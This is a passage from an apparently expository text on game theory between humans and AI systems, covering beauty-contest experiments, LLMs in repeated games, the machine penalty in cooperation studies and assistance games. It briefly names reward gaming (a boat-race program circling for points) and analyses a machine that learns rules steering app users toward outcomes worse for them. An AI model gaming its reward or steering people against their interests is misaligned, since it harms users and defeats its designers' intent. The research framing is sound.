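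*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that first-round guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment clustered near 37. If a large crowd averages 37, the target is two-thirds of that, or 24.7. An AI system built to play equilibrium strategies would guess 0, miss the target by almost 25, and lose to ordinary people.

People can change their level to suit their opponent. In an experiment in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, people faced artificial opponents that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, without knowing when the opponent had changed. More than 95% of them adapted at least partly, and about 80% adapted successfully to all three levels. To predict how a person will play against an AI system, a modeller therefore needs to know how sophisticated that person thinks the system is.

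### What students expected of two chatbots

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 university students play the beauty contest in groups of three for a £3 prize. Each student guessed once against two other students and once against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students didn't learn any results until the end. Their mean guess was 29 against people and 23 against the models.

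In such a small group, a player's own guess noticeably changes the average, so the level-1 guess is 28.6 and the level-2 guess is 16.3. The mean guess against people was almost exactly level 1. The mean against the models was about half a level deeper, but much of the difference came from students who guessed zero, 3 against people and 11 against the models. Without the zeros, the means were 30.5 and 27.2. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average, but 37.7% guessed higher, so the shift in the mean does not describe the typical student.

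About 36% of the students who were strong reasoners chose zero against the models, compared with 10% of the other students. Barak and Costa-Gomes identified the strong reasoners partly through a two-player version of the contest, in which the lower guess always wins, so zero cannot lose. The size of the difference is uncertain because they report the group as 12 people in one place and 17 in another, and the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

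Six of the 11 students who chose zero said the models would be able to reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. This is an odd reason to choose zero, because all three players could share the prize by choosing any same number. The last student expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. Practice may also explain part of the result. Every student played against people first, and among the 54 who had tried other versions before the main contest, the drop was only 4.1 points and not statistically significant.

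Both models guessed 50, the level-0 number. ChatGPT attributed its choice to the "centipede game", which is a different game. The students who chose zero still beat them. Two guesses of 50 and one of 0 average 33.3, so the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0. Any guess below 50 would have won, so winning didn't show the students that they had wrongly predicted their opponents' guesses.

People do not always play differently against a machine. In Colonel Blotto, players divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. *Not Yet* (2026) reports tournaments in which more than 200 people and several popular language models submitted strategies. People outperformed the models, but there was little evidence that they played differently when models joined the pool. In the beauty contest, a player who thinks an opponent is clever has an obvious response, which is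 to guess lower. Colonel Blotto has no such obvious response, which may be one reason the results differ.

### What the standard theories miss

Most tests of these theories have used a few well-known games. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) instead used 2,416 computer-generated two-by-two games and 93,460 decisions from 4,673 people. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent each time and no feedback.

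Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, how often people chose each option, then compared theories with it. A theory's completeness is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the theory also achieves. Nash equilibrium had a completeness of 22%, compared with 82% for a model that combined level-1 reasoning, noisy choice and a dislike of risk.

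Unlike these theories, the network captured how people's noise changes from game to game. The standard models estimate one noise parameter and use it for every game. Zhu and colleagues kept the noisy-choice formula and level-2 reasoning but used a network to set two values for each game, people's own noise and the noise they expect from their opponents. This raised completeness to 96%. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one more percentage point. In the fitted model, people expected their opponents to choose much more randomly than they did themselves.

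Noise was higher in games that were harder to work out, for example because finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or the options were difficult to compare. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new people. In games with a higher index, people took longer to choose and were less sure of their choice, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

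A noise estimate from an easy game will therefore understate people's mistakes in a hard one. The dataset also leaves out games like rock-paper-scissors, in which every equilibrium involves randomising, and it has no AI opponents.

### When each side adapts to the other

These models describe single choices. Many AI systems interact with the same person for months and adjust as they go, so the modeller has to predict what behaviour the two will settle into. A small game with continuous choices shows what can happen.

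Let h be the hours a person spends on an app each day, and m the density of ads during that time. Her cost is h² − 2h + hm, which is the value of the other things she could do with the time (h²), minus her enjoyment of the app (2h), plus the annoyance of the ads (hm). The machine's cost is m² − hm, which is the expense of placing ads (m²) minus the revenue they bring (hm). Each side tries to minimize its cost, and a negative cost is a gain.

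Her cost is lowest where its slope with respect to h, 2h − 2 + m, equals zero, so her best response is h = 1 − m/2. The machine's best response is m = h/2. Both conditions hold only at the Nash equilibrium, h = 0.8 and m = 0.4. If the machine leads, it puts her response into its cost, which becomes 1.5m² − m. This is lowest at m = 1/3, and she responds with h = 5/6. If she leads, she puts the machine's response into her cost, which becomes 1.5h² − 2h and is lowest at h = 2/3.

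| | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| Machine leads | 5/6 | 1/3 | −0.69 | −0.17 |
| Person leads | 2/3 | 1/3 | −0.67 | −0.11 |
| Machine commits to the rule m = 1 − h/2 | 1 | 1/2 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

A machine that leads can benefit the person. In this example, it shows fewer ads because that keeps her on the app longer, and both do better than at the Nash equilibrium.

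How fast the machine adapts can determine which of these points they reach. Suppose they are at the Nash equilibrium and she tries cutting her time to 0.7. If the machine adapts so slowly that m stays at 0.4, her cost rises from −0.64 to −0.63, and she goes back. If the machine responds at once by lowering m to 0.35, her cost falls to −0.665, and she keeps cutting until she reaches 2/3. She can do this without knowing anything about the machine, because she only has to notice how her cost changes when she tries a different time.

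This would explain why people ended up leading the fastest machine in the bar-shrinking experiment by Chasnov and colleagues. The slowest and fastest of the experiment's seven speeds are weaker evidence about games than they look. At the slowest speed the machine always played its Nash action, and at the fastest it copied the person's action, so both settings test whether people can find the lowest point on a fixed curve.

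The information people see also affects how they play. Isa, Wu and colleagues ran a similar game with 30 people in each version in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024). One version showed only the person's current cost, as the size of a circle. Another showed a small map of the costs of nearby actions, calculated as if the machine's action would stay the same. Machines that adapted faster moved people towards the person-led equilibrium in both versions, but people who saw the map played closer to the Nash equilibrium.

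The app game suggests why. At the person-led point, a map that held the ads fixed would show her that 5/6 of an hour is better for her than 2/3. The map would be accurate at every moment, but if she followed it, the machine would add more ads, and the two would drift towards the Nash equilibrium, where she is worse off.

### Steering people by choosing the rule

The last row of the table shows a stronger form of influence. Suppose she never has more than an hour, so the machine's ideal outcome is h = 1 and m = 1/2. The machine commits to the rule m = 1 − h/2, under which the ads thin out the longer she stays. Her cost becomes h²/2 − h, so her best choice is to stay the full hour, even though this leaves her worse off than in any other row.

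Chasnov and colleagues tested two ways for a machine to learn such a rule. In one experiment, the machine went through ten rounds of estimating how the person responded to it and then making a best response to that estimate. Its estimates were accurate, but the process improved the person's outcome and worsened the machine's. In the other experiment, the machine reached its own best outcome by trial and error. It never estimated what people wanted, although its designers had built the rule around the outcome it was meant to reach.

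A ban on profiling users would therefore not prevent steering, since a machine can steer people by tracking its own results. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that limits on the learning algorithms themselves may be necessary when a machine's goals conflict with people's. They also note that a person who reasoned about the machine's rule could reduce its advantage, though the machine could then reason one step further. Their participants had little chance to try this, because they could not see the machine's actions and each trial lasted 20 seconds. In the app game, the user could set a firm limit of 40 minutes a day. If the machine learned that she would not exceed the limit whatever it did, its best response would be to cut the ads to 1/3, the same outcome she gets by leading.

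Some machines estimate what people want in order to help them. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot inferred from ten people's movements how much each cared about following a target. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when people were actively trying and fell quickly when they went passive. A person's payoffs can evidently change within a single task, so a single measurement of them may soon be out of date.

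### How language models play

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The models played ten-round two-by-two games against each other and against simple programmed strategies. They did well in games that reward self-interest and worse in games that require coordination.

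In the prisoner's dilemma, one programmed partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. A player got 8 points a round for mutual cooperation and 10 for defecting against a cooperator, so GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting and would have earned 72 by forgiving its partner. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 did start to cooperate again.

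GPT-4 lost more points by failing to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. A match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gives neither player any. People often solve the problem by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a partner that alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite, so they matched only half the time and it earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns. It could predict its partner's moves but used its predictions only when the prompt asked for one before each choice.

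Newer models differ too much for a single description to fit them all. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were fairly similar in coordination and depth of strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in one-off games.

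The models differ most clearly in the final round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, because nobody can punish a defection there. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Its drop in round ten matches only the first step of the backward reasoning that leads to defection in every round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

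Affonso also reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline did not hold across the company's whole range. Still, an update can turn a model that cooperates about half the time into one that almost always defects, even when the payoffs stay the same.

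Recent models are also better than people at exploiting patterns in an opponent's play. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against programmed opponents with detectable habits. The strongest models won more often than people. Wang and colleagues then used an AI system to search for short programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program that best fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro tracked its opponent in more detail than the one that best fitted people, though a program that predicts a player's choices well may not work the way the player does.

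Smaller models seem to adapt much less. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in a game in which four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. People's contributions typically decline over ten rounds as they see others free-riding, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not cut back when the prompt identified a round as the last. Teo concludes that such a model recognises the type of game and applies a fixed level of reasoning to it, without working through the rounds.

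Some researchers use language models as substitutes for human subjects, who differ in how deeply they reason. A language model picks its words with the same exponential formula that noisy rationality uses to describe people's choices, and users can add noise by raising the temperature. Teo found that a higher temperature makes the model's choices more varied but does not reproduce the human mix of reasoning depths.

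### Choosing a model of play, and noticing that it is wrong

Equilibrium is a reasonable starting point when players have had plenty of practice and feedback, or when one option is visibly best. People may not play a dominant strategy if they can't see that it is dominant. Only 16 of Barak and Costa-Gomes's 72 students ever chose zero in the two-player contests, where it cannot lose. For one-off choices in unfamiliar games, a model of noisy choice with one or two steps of reasoning is a better default, as long as the noise is estimated from games of similar difficulty and stakes. If both sides keep adjusting, the modeller has to specify how each one learns and how fast. To predict how a language model will play, the modeller has to test it with the exact version and prompt that its users will have.

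A wrong model usually produces errors that are mostly in one direction. If pedestrians step out more often than predicted at almost every crossing, more noise is a poor explanation, and the modeller should recheck the assumptions about what pedestrians believe about the car or how much they mind a delay. Averages can hide such errors. For example, a mean guess of 23 looks like a modest shift in everyone's reasoning, and the cluster at zero is visible only in the full set of guesses.

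Changing the payoffs is a sharper test, because the models can predict different outcomes. In the mixed equilibrium of the crossing game, a fine for pedestrians who step out would leave their behaviour unchanged and make cars go less often. In a noisy-choice model with the cars' behaviour held fixed, the fine would make pedestrians step out less often. A few weeks of data from before and after a new fine could show which prediction is more accurate. A modeller can also change something that should make no difference. Akata and colleagues, for example, changed the labels on the options when testing GPT-4.

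Adding parameters will improve almost any model's fit to the data it was built on, so a model must be tested on games or people outside that data, as in Zhu and colleagues' follow-up. Without any data, the modeller can still work out the answer under both exact and noisy choice. For the car that threatens to go once in 100 encounters, the two answers conflict, so the maker would need to measure how pedestrians respond before choosing either policy.

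## Testing the models in experiments on cooperation

A modeller can test a game by paying people to play it. Researchers usually convert the points in the payoff table into money, check that participants understand the rules, and record what they choose. To learn whether people treat machines differently, researchers keep the table the same and change only whether the partner is a person or a machine. In most such experiments, people cooperate less with the machine, a shortfall researchers call the machine penalty.

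If people's payoffs are the same whether their partner is a person or a machine, only their beliefs can explain why they cooperate less with machines. They might expect a machine to defect when it would cooperate, or expect it not to retaliate if they defect. Or their payoffs might differ, because they feel less guilt about taking advantage of a machine. A modeller would have to correct the beliefs in the first case and the payoffs in the second, so the most useful experiments distinguish between these explanations.

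### When the partner has already cooperated

In the trust game, the first mover can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second mover decide. The second mover then chooses either 70 points for each player or 100 for themselves and none for the first mover. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues used this game and a one-off prisoner's dilemma to compare 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each person played one of the two games once, online, for a bonus of up to ¥200 or $2.

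Some participants had a human partner and others had an AI agent. The instructions said that developers were making the agent sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. In fact, the agent chose at random, cooperating at the same rate as people had in the same role. Nobody received the agent's points, and the instructions did not suggest that anyone would.

| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
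|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first mover | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second mover | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The second movers provide the clearest test because they already know that their partner has cooperated, and their choice ends the game. Wrong expectations and fear of retaliation cannot affect that choice, so the gap of 41 percentage points in the United States must come from how people value the outcomes.

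The noisy-choice formula can turn these percentages into payoffs. Let g be the number of points that a second mover subtracts from the 100 because taking it leaves the partner with nothing. She compares 70 with 100 − g, so the logarithm of her odds of cooperating is (g − 30)/t, where t is the noise. If t is 10 points, the American figures imply a g of 41 towards a person and 23 towards an AI, and the Japanese figures imply 37 and 32. If t is 20 points, the gaps between these values double, so a modeller would have to vary the 100-point payoff to estimate t.

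Participants also rated their guilt from 0 to 6 after the game. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner averaged 1.5 if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was an AI. In Japan, people who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 and felt about as guilty when they had exploited a person. This fits the idea that guilt discourages people from exploiting others, but Karpus and colleagues point out that the link is only a correlation. The ratings also leave out anyone whose guilt was strong enough to stop them from exploiting their partner.

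A penalty may still exist in Japan, because the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size that appeared in the Japanese data. The difference between the countries is clear for second movers in the trust game but not statistically significant in the prisoner's dilemma. The American data came from an earlier project that found the same kind of exploitation across nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people, according to *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a statement from LMU Munich.

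### When a person receives the machine's earnings

A game with a human partner and a game with a machine can differ in more than the partner. Someone loses money when a participant takes 70 points from a human, but nobody does when the points come from a machine whose earnings go to no one. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine partners. The instructions for 132 of them left out what happened to the machine's earnings, and a person received the earnings in only nine.

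They then ran their own experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions. Participants chose repeatedly between two ways of splitting money, one better for themselves. In one version they just decided, and in the other they responded to a first move by their partner. The machine's first moves imitated those of people.

| Partner, and who received its earnings | Less selfish choices |
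|---|---|
| Person, who kept them | 30% |
| Machine, another participant | 24% |
| Machine, its programmer | 24% |
| Machine, the machine itself | 13% |
| Machine, nobody | 9% |
| Machine, instructions silent | 14% |

Telling participants that a person would receive the machine's earnings closed about 60% of the gap in cooperation between human partners and machines whose earnings the instructions did not mention. Much of the lower cooperation with machines in earlier studies may therefore reflect a reasonable belief that no person loses money when a machine earns less. The rest of the gap needs another explanation, because a person received the money whether the partner was a human or a machine with a named beneficiary.

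In the main experiment of *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people in Britain played five games online. ChatGPT sometimes decided on behalf of a participant, who received the resulting payoff, so here too a person stood to lose. Participants knew this. In four of the six versions, they chose separately for when the other person decided and for when ChatGPT did.

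In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% of participants cooperated with a person and 49% with ChatGPT. When asked to trust the partner with money, 74% trusted a person and 62% trusted ChatGPT. In the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 units and the other can reject the split, the average offer was 4.81 to a person and 4.53 to ChatGPT. These differences are modest, and asking each participant about both partners may have encouraged some to give different answers.

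The stag hunt, or assurance game, gives better evidence about the cause, because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. Two players who cooperated got 8 each, and two who defected got 4 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 1 and the defector got 5. A player who cares only about money should cooperate if the partner is at least 50% likely to do so. The cooperation rate was still lower with ChatGPT (70%) than with a person (76%).

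The simplest explanation is that participants doubted ChatGPT would cooperate, and they did rate it as less cooperative than people. They were mistaken, since ChatGPT always cooperated in both this game and the prisoner's dilemma. Participants may also have cared less about ChatGPT's payoff than about a person's. Someone who values her partner's payoff at a fifth of her own will risk cooperating if she thinks her partner is at least 39% likely to cooperate, and that threshold rises towards 50% as she cares less about her partner.

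*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports worse outcomes for everyone involved, but this describes only the effect of people's own reactions. Average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt rose when ChatGPT took part, because it was so cooperative.

Participants who did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had decided behaved as they did with a person, even though they expected others to delegate. They may still have taken ChatGPT into account, because about 41% of decisions in this condition went to ChatGPT, and people who averaged their responses to a person and to ChatGPT would have cooperated about 53% of the time instead of 56%, a difference that is hard to notice. In group games, *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) did find less cooperation when people merely knew that others might consult an AI.

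In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in a laboratory experiment, again with an artificial agent that acted for a human. In one-off prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperated equally with the agent and with a person. When they played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent. They were also more likely to defect on the agent than on a person when they expected cooperation, so low expectations of the agent cannot fully explain the difference. The equal cooperation in one-off games need not contradict Dvorak and colleagues, because reliably detecting a seven-point gap between separate groups would require about 800 people in each.

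### Does the threshold for cooperation still work?

The condition for cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), leaves out S, the payoff for cooperating when the partner defects, so it does not account for the risk of cooperating. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) tests a stricter threshold that includes this risk.

Suppose a player thinks her partner is equally likely to defect always or to cooperate until someone defects. If she cooperates until someone defects, she gets R/(1 − d) from the cooperative partner and S + dP/(1 − d) from the defector. If she always defects, she gets T + dP/(1 − d) and P/(1 − d) respectively. Giving each partner half the weight and collecting terms shows that cooperating is at least as good when

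d ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

With the experiment's payoffs of T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, this threshold is 0.58, compared with 0.375 for the older condition. The 1,847 online participants each played ten repeated games with changing partners. After every round, the chance of another round was 0.4, 0.55 or 0.85, depending on the group. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three groups, but only the 0.85 group was above the stricter threshold.

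Participants knew whether they faced a person, an algorithm that imitated people or an algorithm that maximised its own earnings. For each game, the imitator picked one earlier participant at random and copied what that person had done in similar situations. The maximiser had learned to play by trial and error against the imitator. The instructions did not mention that the algorithms' earnings stayed in the research budget.

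| Chance of another round | People cooperating with a person | With the imitator | With the maximiser | Maximiser cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 41% | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% | 100% |

These are first-round choices, excluding each person's first three games. The imitator played as people do, so the gap of 11 to 23 points between the first two columns comes from what people thought or felt about an algorithm, not from how it played. The design cannot separate the effect of guilt from that of mistaken beliefs, because people could still have expected the imitator to play differently from a person. The instructions also didn't mention the algorithm's earnings, so part of the gap may come from the belief that nobody received them.

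The strict threshold predicts no cooperation at 0.4 or 0.55 and full cooperation at 0.85. It poorly predicts how people play with each other, since about half of them cooperated below the threshold. With the maximiser, cooperation was close to zero below the threshold and 48 percentage points higher above it. Blonski and colleagues conclude that algorithms make human cooperation more predictable.

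Learning explains much of this better fit, because participants adjusted to the maximiser, whose first moves the threshold predicted perfectly. In the first game, more than half of the participants cooperated, whichever partner they faced. Below the threshold, the maximiser never opened with cooperation, and by the tenth game almost none of the participants facing it did either.

Above the threshold, 43% of people opened by defecting on an algorithm that always opened by cooperating. People averaged 87 points a round against it, while it averaged 56. Mutual cooperation would have given each 90, so on average people's defections lowered the algorithm's score without raising their own.

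### What a conversation changes

Cheap talk consists of non-binding messages that do not directly affect payoffs. In theory, it makes no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated one it can help players settle on the cooperative equilibrium. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall and colleagues, 2018) showed this effect before modern chatbots existed, using an algorithm that could send pre-programmed messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) recounts that these messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to the level of human pairs.

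Anwar and Georgalos ran the modern version with 234 participants in two British university laboratories. Most of them played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The rest played against each other. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

| Partner and communication | Participants | Rounds in which they cooperated |
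|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | 76% |

People who defected against the chatbot in the games without chat were mostly making a mistake. Suppose a player expects her partner either to cooperate until someone defects or to defect in every round. With payoffs of T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, she should cooperate if she thinks the first is at least 27% likely. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of these games and usually punished defection. Against a partner that punishes a defection by defecting for the rest of the game, constant defection earns 105 points on average, while mutual cooperation earns 150. The difference was worth £3.60 if the computer picked that game for payment.

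One conversation may have corrected the mistake by showing people that the chatbot intended to cooperate. It may also have warned them that the chatbot would retaliate if they defected. Going by the published counts, about 95% of GPT-5.2's contributions to the opening chats included a threat to punish defection, compared with 11% of people's. The experiment therefore shows that conversation works, but it doesn't show which of the two messages was responsible.

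There was no machine penalty with chat, but the study also cannot show that conversation removed one, because no human pairs played without chat. The eight-point advantage for the AI was on the edge of statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three games. Human pairs had 40 seconds to talk instead of 120, and they played in Birmingham, while the people chatting with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos do not expect the change of city to matter. But the group without chat also played in Birmingham, so any difference between the two student populations would affect both main comparisons.

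The partner's character matters too. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 people exchange two rounds of messages with a partner and then play a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. Some played with people and others with an agent built on a language model, and participants knew which they had. The agent's character was selfish, cooperative (it aimed to help the participant), or fair (it balanced its own interest against the common interest, slightly favoring its own).

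People cooperated with the fair agent about as much as with other people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent and almost a full standard deviation less with the selfish agent. The cooperative agent always kept its promises, while the fair agent sometimes broke them. Wang and colleagues found that human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises. This does not mean that designers should make agents break promises, because the three agents also differed in their messages, and the fair agent reached agreements more often than the others.

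Participants cooperated less with the cooperative agent than with human partners, which is the more useful result for a modeller. They rated the agent as more trustworthy and more cooperative than human partners, so they had not mistaken it for a defector, and because they had a new partner each round, they did not have to fear its retaliation. GPT-5.2 avoided this problem in the repeated games, probably because it played with the same person throughout and answered defection with defection.

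### Weighing the explanations

Each explanation has support from a game in which the others should have little or no effect.

| Explanation | Most informative design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People feel less guilt towards machines | Trust game, second mover | Large gap in the US, little or none in Japan |
| People misjudge what the machine will do | Stag hunt | Six-point gap, although ChatGPT always cooperated |
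| People think machines will not retaliate | The same agent in one-off and repeated games | Gap only in the repeated games |

The evidence on retaliation is the weakest. Retaliation is possible only when there is another round, so the pattern in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment is consistent with people fearing retaliation less from machines. But repetition also gives people more chances to learn and to feel guilty, so the comparison does not isolate fear. Small differences in the perceived chance of retaliation can change which strategy has the higher expected score. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, constant defection earns 185 points against a partner that never retaliates and 105 against one that always does, while cooperating earns 150. Defection is therefore the better choice on average whenever a player thinks the chance of retaliation is below 44%. A direct test would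 pair two groups with the same agent and tell only one group how it responds to defection.

The evidence is strongest for guilt, at least in the United States, but people still have feelings towards machines. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, describes experiments in which more than 6,000 people could pay to punish an unfair partner. They punished algorithms as often as they punished people, and were about as angry. A model that removes social feelings when the partner is a machine would therefore predict too little punishment. With machines, people seem to stay angry at being treated badly but become less reluctant to treat their partner badly.

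### Putting the partner into the payoffs

These results are a problem for any model that takes people's payoffs from their dealings with other people and assumes they stay the same with a machine. The pedestrian at the crossing, for example, gets 3 by going and 2 by waiting if the car always yields. Suppose she also feels guilt worth 1.5 when she makes a human driver brake, but only 0.5 when the car has no driver. Going is then worth 1.5 with a human driver and 2.5 without one. If the noise in her choices is 0.5, she steps out in front of 27% of human drivers and 73% of driverless cars. A modeller who had only watched her with human drivers would expect 27% for both.

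A better model gives the person three separate quantities: her own money, a weight on what happens to whoever benefits from the machine's earnings, and a belief about how the machine will play. The weight will depend on the country and on whether people can see a human beneficiary. The belief should change with experience, as it seems to have done among people who played the silent chatbot, where the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. If a modeller treats mistaken beliefs as fixed payoffs, the model will predict that cooperation with machines stays lower even when people would learn. If a modeller treats a lack of guilt as a mistaken belief, the model will wrongly predict that experience corrects it.

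Estimates of these quantities come from narrow samples. Anwar and Georgalos tested students, and most of the other experiments used people who take online studies for small payments. Blonski and colleagues saw more cooperation below the threshold than some earlier laboratory experiments had, and suggest this may be partly because their online participants lacked university training. A modeller who relies on data from students could therefore misjudge how the general public behaves, even with human partners.

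Many of the machine partners were also simpler than the systems people encounter in daily life. Karpus and colleagues' agent chose at random with fixed probabilities, and Dvorak and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers before the experiment began. Neither partner responded to what participants did, so participants could not persuade it or learn how it would react to them. GPT-5.2 did respond, but it had no memory of earlier games, so participants could not build a reputation with it.

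The stakes were small, so the results may not hold when more money is involved. In the trust game, guilt towards a person was estimated at 41 points, worth 82 cents. If guilt stays at that level as the stakes rise, it will hardly affect a decision about thousands of dollars, and people will exploit humans and machines alike. If guilt grows with the harm done, the machine penalty could stay as large as it is with a two-dollar bonus. Repeating the trust game with ten and a hundred times the money would show which is closer to the truth.

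## Modelling an AI system that does not know what the person wants

In the experiments on cooperation, researchers wrote the payoff table and explained it to the players. An AI assistant is rarely given one. Someone who asks it to plan a holiday knows roughly how she would rank possible trips, but the assistant has to infer this from what she says and does. Writing the goal down in advance can go wrong, as it did with the program that circled a lagoon for points instead of finishing a boat race.

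*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's payoff is the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Such games are now called assistance games.

### The parts of an assistance game

The game has a set of world states, such as the possible arrangements of blocks on a table. The person and the robot each have their own set of actions. The current state and the two actions together determine the probability of each possible next state. A parameter θ (theta) describes what the person wants. At every step, both players get the same reward,

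R(s, a, b; θ),

where s is the state, a is the person's action and b is the robot's. Later rewards count for less, by the same weight d as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Finally, there is a prior, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ before play begins. Both players know the prior.

The game starts with a random draw of θ from the prior. Only the person sees θ, which stays the same until the end. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did.

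Because the players share every reward, neither can gain by deceiving the other. The robot can help only as far as it can work out θ from the person's behaviour. This gives her a reason to act informatively and the robot a reason to learn, even though the game has no separate reward for teaching or learning.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already studied an assistant that cannot see its user's goal. The user follows a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for every state and goal. She is modelled as part of the environment, so she never changes her behaviour to help the assistant work out her goal.

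That simplification still allows useful results. In one version, the assistant earns a bonus of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the user's next action. Fern and colleagues prove that an assistant that always predicts the most likely action misses, on average, no more bonuses than the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain the assistant is about the user's goal at the start. If the goal is equally likely to be any of 1,024 folders on a computer, the entropy is 10 bits, so the assistant misses at most 10 bonuses on average. To see why, suppose the goal fully determines the user's actions. Any action that the assistant failed to predict had a probability of at most one half, so seeing it rules out goals that together had a probability of at least one half.

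Assistance games also resemble the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has aims of their own. The robot in an assistance game has no separate aims, so it needs no compensation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, since designers who knew the right reward function could program it in. This is a strong assumption, and assistance games leave out Salib and Goldstein's first premise, that training can give a system goals its developers never intended.

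### Paperclips and staples

An example from the same paper shows how sharing payoffs leads a person to teach a robot. The two make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

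The robot's decision is the simpler one. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot needs only the average θ under its current belief. If that average is m, 90 paperclips are worth 90m, 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), and 50 of each are worth 50. The robot should therefore make 90 paperclips if m is above 5/9, 90 staples if m is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between.

Suppose the person ignores the robot and makes whatever she values most. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. A robot that sees two paperclips concludes that θ is between 1/2 and 1. The average is 3/4, so it makes 90 paperclips. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from her behaviour in this way, assuming that she acts as if nobody were watching.

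Now let θ be 0.51, so that the person likes paperclips very slightly more. If she makes two paperclips, she earns 1.02 and the robot's 90 paperclips earn 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she earns only 1, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making two paperclips is better in isolation by 0.02, but it reduces later earnings by 4.10 because the robot can't tell from it whether her preference is slight or strong.

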